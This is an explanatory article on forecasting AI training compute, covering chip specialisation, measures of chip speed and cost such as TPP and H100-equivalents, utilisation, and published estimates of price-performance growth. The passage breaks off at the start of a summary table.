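# Forecasting AI training compute: specialised chips, other hardware and uncertain trends in chip speed

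## Chips, training compute and the sum that links them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does each second. Developers train models on accelerators, chips that do a narrow range of calculations faster or more cheaply than general-purpose processors can. Forecasting the training compute available in, say, 2030 therefore requires estimating how much money will be spent on these chips and how much calculation each dollar will buy.

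The amount of computation a dollar buys is the harder part to reason about, and it raises two questions. The first is whether chips will keep improving because designers specialise them further for AI, or whether the gains will have to come from something else, such as smaller transistors, faster memory or a different kind of hardware. The second is how much it matters to the forecast if nobody can answer the first.

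### Why AI training suits specialised chips

A neural network stores what it has learned as grids of numbers, called matrices, and processes its input mostly by multiplying matrices together. Multiplying a matrix of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns gives *m* × *n* entries, each the sum of *k* products. This takes about 2 × *m* × *k* × *n* operations, because each product requires a multiplication and an addition. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) sets out an operation count for a transformer layer in which every main term comes from matrix multiplication. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) found that matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the operations in training one layer of BERT, a language model from 2018.

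Matrix multiplication is also unusually easy to plan for. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids takes 2 billion operations on only 2 million input numbers, and each number is used in 1,000 products. No step depends on a decision made along the way, so a designer can lay out the whole calculation in circuitry in advance and leave out most of the hardware that a chip needs to handle unpredictable steps.

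That machinery uses a lot of energy. Before a programmable chip does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the inputs. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2023) put the energy for this preparation at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against 1.5 picojoules for the 16-bit multiplication and addition that follow, so about 95% of the energy is overhead. An instruction that multiplies two small grids of numbers needs the same 30 picojoules of preparation but does 110 picojoules of arithmetic. Nvidia's first such instructions covered 128 operations each, counting multiplications and additions separately, which cuts the energy per operation from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, roughly a fourteenfold saving. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, and modern chips use less energy throughout, so the ratio is more useful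 than the absolute values.

Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) goes further in the same direction. Its core is a grid of multipliers, 128 by 128 in most versions. *How to Think About TPUs* explains that each multiplier holds one of the network's stored numbers, multiplies it by an input from one neighbour, adds the partial sum from another and passes the total on. Intermediate results never go back to memory. This saves a lot of energy, since by Dally's figures reading one 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, over 400 times the energy of the arithmetic. The multipliers need very little control circuitry, which makes the chip cheap to run but poorly suited to any calculation whose next step depends on the data.

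But speeding up one kind of operation has diminishing returns. *MatrixFlow* (2025) cites earlier work finding that matrix multiplication takes more than 99% of a transformer's running time on a processor with no acceleration. On Nvidia chips with dedicated matrix circuitry, Ivanov and colleagues measured 61% for a transformer layer. The remaining 39% went to operations that make up 0.2% of the arithmetic but move a lot of data. An infinitely fast matrix multiplier would therefore have made the layer only about 2.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.39).

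### From general processors to single-purpose chips

Chips differ in how specialised they are for particular calculations. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in any laptop or server, is the most flexible. A GPU, originally designed for drawing graphics, has many simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. Some GPUs also have matrix units, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Custom AI chips, such as the TPU and Amazon's Trainium, leave out most of the GPU circuitry used for other work. The most specialised chips have circuits that suit only one kind of model, such as a transformer, and lose their value if developers switch to another kind.

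Specialised chips can be far more efficient than general-purpose ones. A lecture in Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, compares chips on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. GPU cores do five to seven times as much of this work per unit of chip area as CPU cores do. A chip with circuits for that task alone matches a CPU core's performance using about a thousandth of the area and a hundredth of the power. The Fourier transform is a small, completely fixed calculation and AI training is neither, so these ratios show how far specialisation can go in principle but are weak evidence of how much more AI chips could gain from it.

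Nvidia's datacenter GPUs have become increasingly specialised for neural networks, so the popular contrast between GPUs and special-purpose chips is misleading. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) trace this change in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Nvidia added native 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, because neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, then tensor cores in 2017 and 4-bit formats in 2024. Over the same period, it gave lower priority to the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulation needs.

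The specifications of Rubin, Nvidia's current AI chip, show the result. By Nvidia's figures, one Rubin GPU peaks at 17,500 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers in its matrix units, 130 trillion on ordinary 32-bit numbers and 33 trillion on 64-bit numbers. A physicist who needs 64-bit numbers gets about one five-hundredth of the speed that an AI developer gets with 8-bit numbers on the same chip. Apparently in response, Nvidia plans a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulation in 2028, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports.

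Custom chips no longer differ greatly from GPUs. Early TPUs delivered much better performance per dollar than the GPUs of their day, but GPUs with tensor cores have been changing quickly to fill the same niche, according to *How to Scale Your Model* by Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025). In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s and Google's TPU v6e at about 910 trillion, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the same book. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs still have features that TPUs lack, for genomics and for analysing networks of linked data, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Even so, a forecaster who counts every GPU as "general-purpose" will misclassify a good deal of past specialisation.

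Specialising a chip is also risky because, as Austin and colleagues point out, designers have to guess what AI methods will look like when the chip arrives, often two or three years later. Google guessed correctly when it chose matrix multiplication, but if neural networks had changed in some basic way, a TPU might have been unable to run them.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

For decades hardly anyone needed to make that bet, because general-purpose processors improved so fast. Two trends that people often confuse drove this improvement.

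Moore's law concerns the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. That number doubled roughly every two years from the 1960s until the 2010s, and each doubling has taken longer since then, according to *AI Chips* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Dennard scaling concerns power. In the 1970s Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by 30% and lower its voltage by the same proportion. The area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), times the square of the voltage, times the number of switches per second. Capacitance falls to 0.7 and the squared voltage to 0.49, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.43 times as often:

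0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 ≈ 0.49

Each transistor therefore took up half the area and used half the power. A chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, run over 40% faster and get no hotter. This is how clock speeds rose from 1 MHz in 1975 to 3 GHz in 2004 (figures from Computer Atlas' *Dennard Scaling*).

It stopped working around 2005, because engineers could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking too much current when switched off. If the voltage stays constant, the same sum gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 ≈ 1, so each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Even if the clock speed does not increase, the chip's power rises by 40% a generation. Moore's law continued for years afterwards, but the extra transistors could no longer all run faster.

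Designers first responded by putting several processor cores on one chip. Extra cores help only with work that can be divided into parallel pieces. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. In a set of slides, the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) blames this limit for the end of the "easy" multicore era. The remaining option was to use less energy per operation, most reliably by removing overhead. Hennessy and Patterson, in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), therefore expected hardware designed for particular domains to lead further progress.

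Slower CPU improvement also changed the economics of specialised chips. When CPUs were improving quickly, a specialised chip could become obsolete before it had repaid its design costs. CSET calculates that an AI chip 1,000 times as efficient as a CPU has a lead equal to 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's law. The lead lasts longer if CPUs improve more slowly.

Transistors still matter. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion of them on two pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The record of specialised chips mixes gains from smaller transistors with gains from a closer fit to the task, so the first of the two questions has no quick answer.

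### The basic sum

The link from chips to training compute is a multiplication:

**training compute = dollars of hardware × price-performance × seconds of training × utilisation**

Price-performance is the peak FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. The formula is equivalent to a more familiar one from the research group EleutherAI, in which training compute equals the number of GPUs times the actual speed of each times the training time. Dividing the dollars by the price of a GPU gives the number of GPUs, and multiplying a GPU's peak speed by utilisation gives its actual speed.

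Price-performance, the computation a chip does per dollar, can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. These comparisons are based on figures in *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on Rubin systems and trains one model on all of them for 100 days.

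| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending | $10 billion | Assumption |
| Cost per GPU, with its share of the system | $100,000 | $40 billion per gigawatt ÷ 400,000 GPUs |
| Peak speed per GPU, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Nvidia |
| Training time | 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds | Assumption (100 days) |
| Utilisation | 30% | Assumption |

The cost is the least certain of these numbers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects Rubin to bring the company $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt of data centre, according to finanzen.at's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia's Next-Gen Vera Rubin Chips Will Generate $40 Billion* (2026). Nvidia's specifications list 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, or 400,000 per gigawatt, which works out to $100,000 per GPU. That includes Nvidia's processors and networking as well as the GPU, but not the building or power supply. The 30% utilisation figure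 matches the one Ivanov and colleagues cite for well-optimised training code around 2019.

Price-performance comes to 1.75 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 100,000 = 1.75 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar, and the sum is:

10¹⁰ × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.30 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

EleutherAI's rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter (a stored number in the network) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Running the model forward takes 2 of these, and working out the corrections takes the other 4. By this rule, 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model of 5 trillion parameters on 150 trillion tokens, if every token used every parameter.

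The answer depends a good deal on the number format and on what the chip price includes. If the developer trains in 16-bit numbers, the peak speed is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the total drops to about 1.0 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI, counting only the price of the accelerator, finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" per second, meaning operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Rubin at $100,000 gives the same figure (1.75 × 10¹¹ × 8), but that doesn't mean chips failed to improve for a year, because the $100,000 also covers the surrounding system.

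Because the sum multiplies its inputs, an error about chips changes the answer as much as an error of the same proportion about budgets. How much uncertainty about chips matters therefore depends on how large it is compared with uncertainty about the other inputs. If two forecasters disagree only about whether price-performance will grow by 30% or 50% a year, their answers will differ by a factor of 1.8 after four years. If they disagree instead about whether spending will grow by 50% or 100% a year, the factor is 3.2. These rates are invented, but past growth also suggests that better chips matter less than the other inputs. In an Epoch AI analysis that IAPS cites, better chips accounted for about 27% of the growth in training compute, using more chips for 40% and longer training runs for 33%. That split may not last, since runs cannot keep getting longer.

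To turn the sum into a forecast, a forecaster first chooses a measure of chip speed and cost, estimates how fast it has improved and works out what caused the improvement. The forecaster then judges how long each cause can continue, whether in transistors and memory, specialised designs or other kinds of hardware. That judgement goes into the sum along with spending, time and utilisation. Finally, the forecaster calculates the error in the result and checks how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

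## Choosing a measure of chip speed and cost

A chip's speed depends on the number format it works with, so a forecast has to begin with a choice of measure. Nvidia's Rubin is about four times as fast as the H100 for a developer who uses 16-bit numbers on both chips (4,000 trillion FLOP/s against 989 trillion), and nearly nine times as fast for one who uses 8-bit numbers on both (17,500 trillion against about 1,980 trillion). A developer who moves from 16-bit numbers on the H100 to 8-bit numbers on Rubin gets a speedup of almost 18 times.

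### Peak speed and number formats

Peak FLOP/s, listed on a chip's specification sheet, is the number of operations the chip would do each second if its arithmetic circuits were always busy. It depends heavily on the number format (how many bits represent each number) because circuits for shorter numbers are smaller.

One option is to compare every chip in the same number format. This keeps a trend consistent over many years, but it leaves out any gains developers made by switching to shorter numbers. For example, Rubin's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is under 1% of its 8-bit speed.

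The opposite option is to take each chip's peak in its fastest format. This counts every gain from shorter numbers, even gains that training cannot use. OpenAI's Jalapeño is a chip for inference (running a finished model). According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), it peaks at 3,400 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and 13,400 trillion on 4-bit numbers, but the 4-bit format may not be precise enough for training. Jalapeño counts as 6.8 H100s if each chip uses its fastest format, but only 1.7 if both use 8-bit numbers.

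Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and its specification sheets often list a "sparse" peak that counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. The "dense" peak excludes them and is the safer measure for training. For Blackwell Ultra, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, Tom's Hardware lists 20,000 trillion sparse and 15,000 trillion dense FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. The 10,000 trillion FLOP/s it lists for 8-bit numbers is a sparse peak, and the dense peak is about half that.

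Total Processing Performance (TPP) is meant to put all formats on one scale. It is the peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and its 8-bit peak gives the same result (1,980 × 8). US export rules use TPP so that one threshold can cover chips with different formats. *The case for fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives the current limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Epoch AI's "bit-operations" per dollar use the same measure on a different scale.

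Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many AI chips the main designers have sold, counts chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed for dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Three hypothetical chips illustrate how the two measures differ in their treatment of shorter numbers. Chip A has circuits only for 16-bit numbers and processes shorter ones no faster. Chip B adds 8-bit circuits that run twice as fast, and chip C adds 4-bit circuits that double the speed again.

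| Chip | Shortest format | Peak in that format (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16-bit | 1,000 | 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 | 0.5 |
| B | 8-bit | 2,000 | 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 | 1.0 |
| C | 4-bit | 4,000 | 4,000 × 4 = 16,000 | 1.0 |

TPP shows no progress from A to C, while H100-equivalents include the gain from 16 bits to 8 but not from 8 to 4. Which measure is more accurate depends on whether models trained with shorter numbers are as good. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it believes the major labs now use them widely for both training and inference. If so, TPP understates those labs' gains. But designers cannot keep halving the number of bits, so a forecast that extends the trend in 8-bit speed partly assumes that a one-time gain will repeat.

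Epoch AI adds that the choice of number format rarely matters, since peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, which leaves TPP unchanged. The newest chips do not follow that rule, so their TPP figures mean little without the format. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 in 16-bit numbers and 140,000 in 8-bit, and Jalapeño's is about 27,000 in 8-bit and 54,000 in 4-bit.

Counting chips is worse than any of these. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer TPUs were more powerful.

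### What counts as cost and power

Prices need as much care as speeds, because some include the chip designer's profit and others don't. Epoch AI uses the price that the final customer pays. For Nvidia's chips, this includes Nvidia's profit. For TPUs, it has meant what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, so it includes no profit for Google. This helps explain why, in Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered only 2.3 times as much. The TPU figure is right for forecasting Google's own training runs but too high for a company that rents or buys TPUs from Google. Epoch AI plans to adjust its prices now that Google sells TPUs to others.

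Neither price covers servers, networking or buildings, so dividing a company's whole data-centre budget by the price of bare chips will overstate how many it can buy.

Speed per watt matters when electricity is scarcer than money. The basic sum then uses watts and FLOP/s per watt instead of dollars and price-performance. Epoch AI takes a chip's power from its rating, roughly the most it can draw for long periods, and warns that a whole data centre draws about twice the total rating of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so one gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them after overheads, rather than 1.4 million. Like speed per dollar, speed per watt depends on the number format, and it also leaves out price.

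### Utilisation

No training run reaches the peak. For a language model, the usual formula for utilisation is:

**utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

The numerator is calculated using the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. It excludes extra work, such as recalculating results that the system had no room to store. Chips spend most of the remaining time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

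Meta reported utilisation of 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its 2024 language model. Shafiq and Biewer put the usual range in 2026 at 35–50% for well-optimised work and as low as 10–20% for the rest. They also cite the cloud company CoreWeave's report of more than 50% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation. Utilisation in well-optimised work has therefore changed much less than chips have, which makes it one of the easier inputs to forecast.

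It is also easy to misuse. Meta trained on H100s in 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, or about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That speed is only 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak, so a forecaster who multiplies the 8-bit peak by Meta's 40% gets twice the speed that Meta achieved. The earlier estimate for $10 billion of Rubin systems may be too high for a similar reason, because it combines an 8-bit peak with a 30% utilisation figure from around 2019. If 8-bit training on Rubin reached only 20% utilisation, the total would fall from 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 3.0 × 10²⁷.

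Companies sometimes publish scaling efficiency, a percentage that is easy to mistake for utilisation. Google reported in November 2026 that its Ironwood TPUs (the TPU v7) scaled up to 4,096 chips with 96% efficiency in a standard training test. This means that each chip lost little speed as the job grew, but the figure does not measure how close any chip came to its peak speed.

### Measured speed and why it differs

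Peak arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to how fast a chip runs inference. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters it uses from memory. When serving a single user, the chip does only about two operations on each parameter it reads, so its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time.

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 comes close to isolating the effect of memory on speed. The chips have the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory. They therefore have the same peak FLOP/s, TPP and H100-equivalents, yet the H200 runs one large Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm.

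Memory bandwidth alone is not a reliable measure either. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates a maximum speed for GLM-5, a large Chinese model, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The server can read 64,000 gigabytes per second and each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes, which allows roughly 3,000 tokens per second for one user. The best result SemiAnalysis had recorded on any system with conventional software was 256 tokens per second, for short prompts. Most of the gap comes from delays in starting and coordinating thousands of small programs on the chip. Software that merges them into one program reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s, even though it used 8-bit numbers, which take twice as long to read as 4-bit ones.

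Chip speed can also be measured instead of calculated. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes InferenceX, the company's open benchmark, which runs published models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. It records tokens per second per chip and per megawatt, cost per million tokens, and energy per token. One part of the benchmark, AgentX, replays the pattern of recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write that long agent sessions of this kind now make up most inference traffic.

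Even measured results vary with how many users a server handles at once. Serving more users together produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The ratio between two chips therefore depends on the speed per user that the tester requires.

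The AA-AgentPerf benchmark shows how large this effect can be. It counts how many coding agents a system can serve at once while meeting set speed targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. The ratio is 41, compared with about 2.5 for dense 8-bit peak speed. The H200 probably only just met the targets, and if so, a slower target would make the ratio much smaller.

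Software changes the results too. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that better software doubled Nvidia's throughput on the same hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes such tests as a snapshot for one model, scale and platform. They are useful to someone buying chips now, but hard to use for measuring a ten-year trend because the models and software change over that time.

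### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index falls between a specification sheet and a benchmark. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced it to account for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. An earlier academic model, in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), uses similar inputs: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronise.

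The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once on a fixed agent workload. Each request has a history of 262,000 tokens that the system has already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new tokens, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The stored histories take up a lot of memory, and the chip has to read them again as it works. A large model also has to be spread over several chips, which constantly exchange results. By this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s.

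In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's estimates of all the AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the chips' total capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold, while their total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up 50% of peak speed by mid-2026 but about 73% of agent capacity. Both growth figures include the increase in the number of chips, so neither measures improvement per chip or per dollar.

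The 90% interval for the growth figure of 4.6 is 4.2 to 5.1, but this covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies had sold. The index may be off by more. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The growth figure would still be right if every chip fell short by half, but it would be too high if the newest chips fell short by more than older ones, perhaps because their software is less mature.

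The difference between the two growth rates is also unlikely to last. In Epoch AI's model, agent capacity per GPU rises only 2.2-fold from GB300 to Rubin, while dense 8-bit peak speed rises about 3.5-fold, from roughly 5,000 trillion to 17,500 trillion FLOP/s. For that generation, peak speed will probably rise faster than the index. If the difference did last, using the wrong rate would put a forecast out by a factor of about 10 after four years ((4.6 ÷ 2.6)⁴ ≈ 9.8).

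### Does one trend line still fit?

Shafiq and Biewer, who study compute governance and chip hardware, argue that no single trend can describe AI hardware any more. One of their reasons is that trends in peak speed measure computation that mostly goes unused. Engineers can also raise utilisation, the share of peak speed actually used, without changing the peak, for instance by using different chips to process a prompt and generate the answer.

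Their stronger reason is that chip designs are diverging. Analysts often track the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Groq's chips have no HBM, because Groq builds the memory into the processor, so a forecaster who tracked only HBM would miss them. Yet these chips can move 150 terabytes of data per second, compared with 8 for a B200.

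Shafiq and Biewer make a similar claim about FLOP. A chip from the South Korean company FuriosaAI works on larger blocks of data than a GPU's matrix multiplications do, and they argue that one of its operations does more than a GPU's. This is less convincing, because the larger calculation still consists of multiplications and additions that can be counted. The design instead changes how often the chip has to fetch data, which ought to show up as higher utilisation.

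One article proposes a separate model for each type of chip, with its own bottlenecks in design, manufacturing and deployment. A commenter on the article argued instead that one measure based on information theory could cover every type. Neither approach yet has a long series of past data for forecasters to use.

Shafiq and Biewer concede that GPU-type designs are likely to dominate until 2028, so extending the current trend may not cause large errors before then. Sales support this view, since the five companies that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. A forecast to 2035, however, needs some allowance for a design that the trend does not cover.

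### Matching the measure to the question

Training forecasts can usually use peak operations as the measure. Training compute is already a count of operations, so no conversion is needed. A training run also processes huge numbers of tokens together, so the chip uses each parameter many times per read, and memory limits its speed less than in inference. There is also much more historical data, since Epoch AI keeps specifications for over 180 accelerators.

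The main exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from their scores. In one of Google's November 2026 tests, 640 TPUs trained a model to write code this way, generating attempts and learning from them at the same time. As generating attempts takes up more of a training run, the run's speed depends more on memory and links, and utilisation figures from older runs become less reliable for forecasting.

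| Question | Suitable measure | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| How much training compute will a budget buy? | Dense peak FLOP/s per dollar, in the format developers train in | Utilisation in the same format; prices that cover the same items as the budget |
| How much training compute will a power supply allow? | Dense peak FLOP/s per watt | Power for the whole data centre |
| How much have chips improved apart from shorter numbers? | TPP, or peak FLOP/s in one fixed format | The same format throughout, if TPP varies with it |
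| How large is the world's stock of AI chips? | H100-equivalents | Dense 8-bit peaks for every chip |
| How many agents could that stock serve? | Inference Performance Index | A similar workload |
| Which chip should a company buy for a model it already has? | Measured throughput per dollar | The speed its users need |

Several signs suggest that a forecaster has picked the wrong measure. If the trend jumps when a new number format appears but TPP hardly changes, the jump partly reflects the change in format. If the implied utilisation of a well-run training job is only 10%, someone has usually divided by the peak speed for a format the developer did not use, or by the peak for sparse computation. If a supposed hardware trend rises after a software update, it includes software gains as well as hardware gains. If customers pay more for a chip that scores no higher than its predecessor, as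 is true of the H200 on every peak measure, the score probably leaves out something they need.

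## Estimating how fast chips have improved

Published estimates of annual growth in price-performance range from about 15% to nearly 70%. Analysts all use much the same statistical method, and most of the spread comes from choices they make before applying it: which chips to include, how much weight to give each one, which number format to use and what start date to use.

### Fitting a trend

If price-performance grows by the same percentage every year, a plot of it against time curves upwards, but a plot of its logarithm is a straight line. Analysts therefore take the logarithm of each chip's price-performance and find the line that best fits those values against the chips' release dates:

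**ln(price-performance) = a + b × release date in years**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope. The best fit is usually the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The yearly factor, by which price-performance multiplies each year, is eᵇ, where e is about 2.718. It converts to a doubling time and back like this:

**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly factor)**

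**yearly factor = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time)**

For example, a slope of 0.30 means growth of 35% a year (a factor of 1.35) and a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.3 years.

Some analysts report how fast costs fall rather than how fast price-performance grows, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. If the cost of a given speed falls by 30% a year, price-performance grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.43 a year, not 1.30. Over ten years, a factor of 1.43 compounds to a 35-fold improvement, and 1.30 to a 14-fold one.

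Analysts usually estimate an interval by resampling the data, which is called bootstrapping. From a dataset of 50 chips, a computer draws 50 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some chips appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a new line to this sample and repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes gives a 90% interval. This interval shows how much the slope depends on which chips happened to be in the dataset, but it doesn't account for errors in the price data or show whether the trend will continue.

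### Estimates from 2020 to 2023

Asya Bergal's *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2020) tracks the cheapest computation on sale, using 38,138 retail prices for 352 GPUs. To keep one-off bargains from distorting the trend, Bergal dropped the cheapest 5% of prices in each period of 10 or 30 days and fitted a line through the cheapest of the rest. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the cost of a given speed fell tenfold in about 17 years, so price-performance grew by only 15% a year. The tenfold fall took about 10 years in 16-bit arithmetic (26% a year) and about 4.5 years for the combined 16-bit multiplication and addition that tensor cores carry out (67% a year).

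Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI (2022) merged two datasets into one of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. They left out older GPUs, which predate general-purpose computing on graphics chips and mostly lack official speed figures. In 32-bit arithmetic, price-performance grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. This is more than twice Bergal's rate for the same number format, which may be partly because Bergal followed only the cheapest computation, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted all the GPUs. When they kept only the GPUs with the best price-performance each month, growth fell to 27% a year. They also doubted Bergal's fastest trend because they believed it rested on only nine data points.

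Growth was faster, at 40% a year, for 26 GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that this partly reflected AI labs moving to better GPUs as their budgets grew, which would raise the measured growth rate even if the GPUs on sale improved no faster. They preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, 33 of them with prices. Price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year, with a wide 90% interval of 27% to 54%. The study also shows why 32-bit arithmetic had become a poor measure for AI. An AMD gaming card, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, had the best 32-bit price-performance, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as much per dollar with 4-bit numbers. On average, chips with matrix units were about eight times as fast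 when using those units for 16-bit numbers as they were in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A developer could therefore gain three doublings at once by changing number format, which would take about seven years at the trend rate for 32-bit speed.

### Current estimates

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the most quoted recent figure. To make prices comparable, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs by eight and adjusted for inflation. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave a similar rate, a doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

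*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) compares the cost of storing AI-generated content with the cost of generating it again. As part of this comparison, it fits the same kind of line to data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's database. It reports that the cost of 16-bit speed in matrix units fell by 30% a year, which means price-performance grew by 43% a year. When each chip's shortest number format is used instead, the cost fell by 41% a year and price-performance grew by 69%.

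All these trends give each chip model one point on the graph, however many units the designer sold. The headline figure on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, 49% a year since 2023, comes from a different method that counts what buyers actually bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates:

**price-performance = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)**

Σ means a sum over every type of chip, and TPP is peak speed times the number of bits. The result is the chips' average price-performance, weighted by the money spent on each. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent about $60 billion. About $32 billion of this went on the GB300, which had 2.33 times the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price, and $15.5 billion went on the GB200, which had 1.76 times. Including the other chips, the average is about 2.3 times.

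The series covers 24 chips over twelve quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. A line fitted to the logarithms of the quarterly averages rises by about 0.0998 a quarter, or 0.399 a year. Since e^0.399 ≈ 1.49, this is growth of about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

The table shows the estimates on one scale. The 2020 and 2022 estimates have 95% intervals, and the others have 90% intervals.

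| Source | Chips and period | Speed measure | Growth in price-performance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 352 GPUs at retail prices, 2011–2020 | Ordinary 32-bit | 15% (14–15%) |
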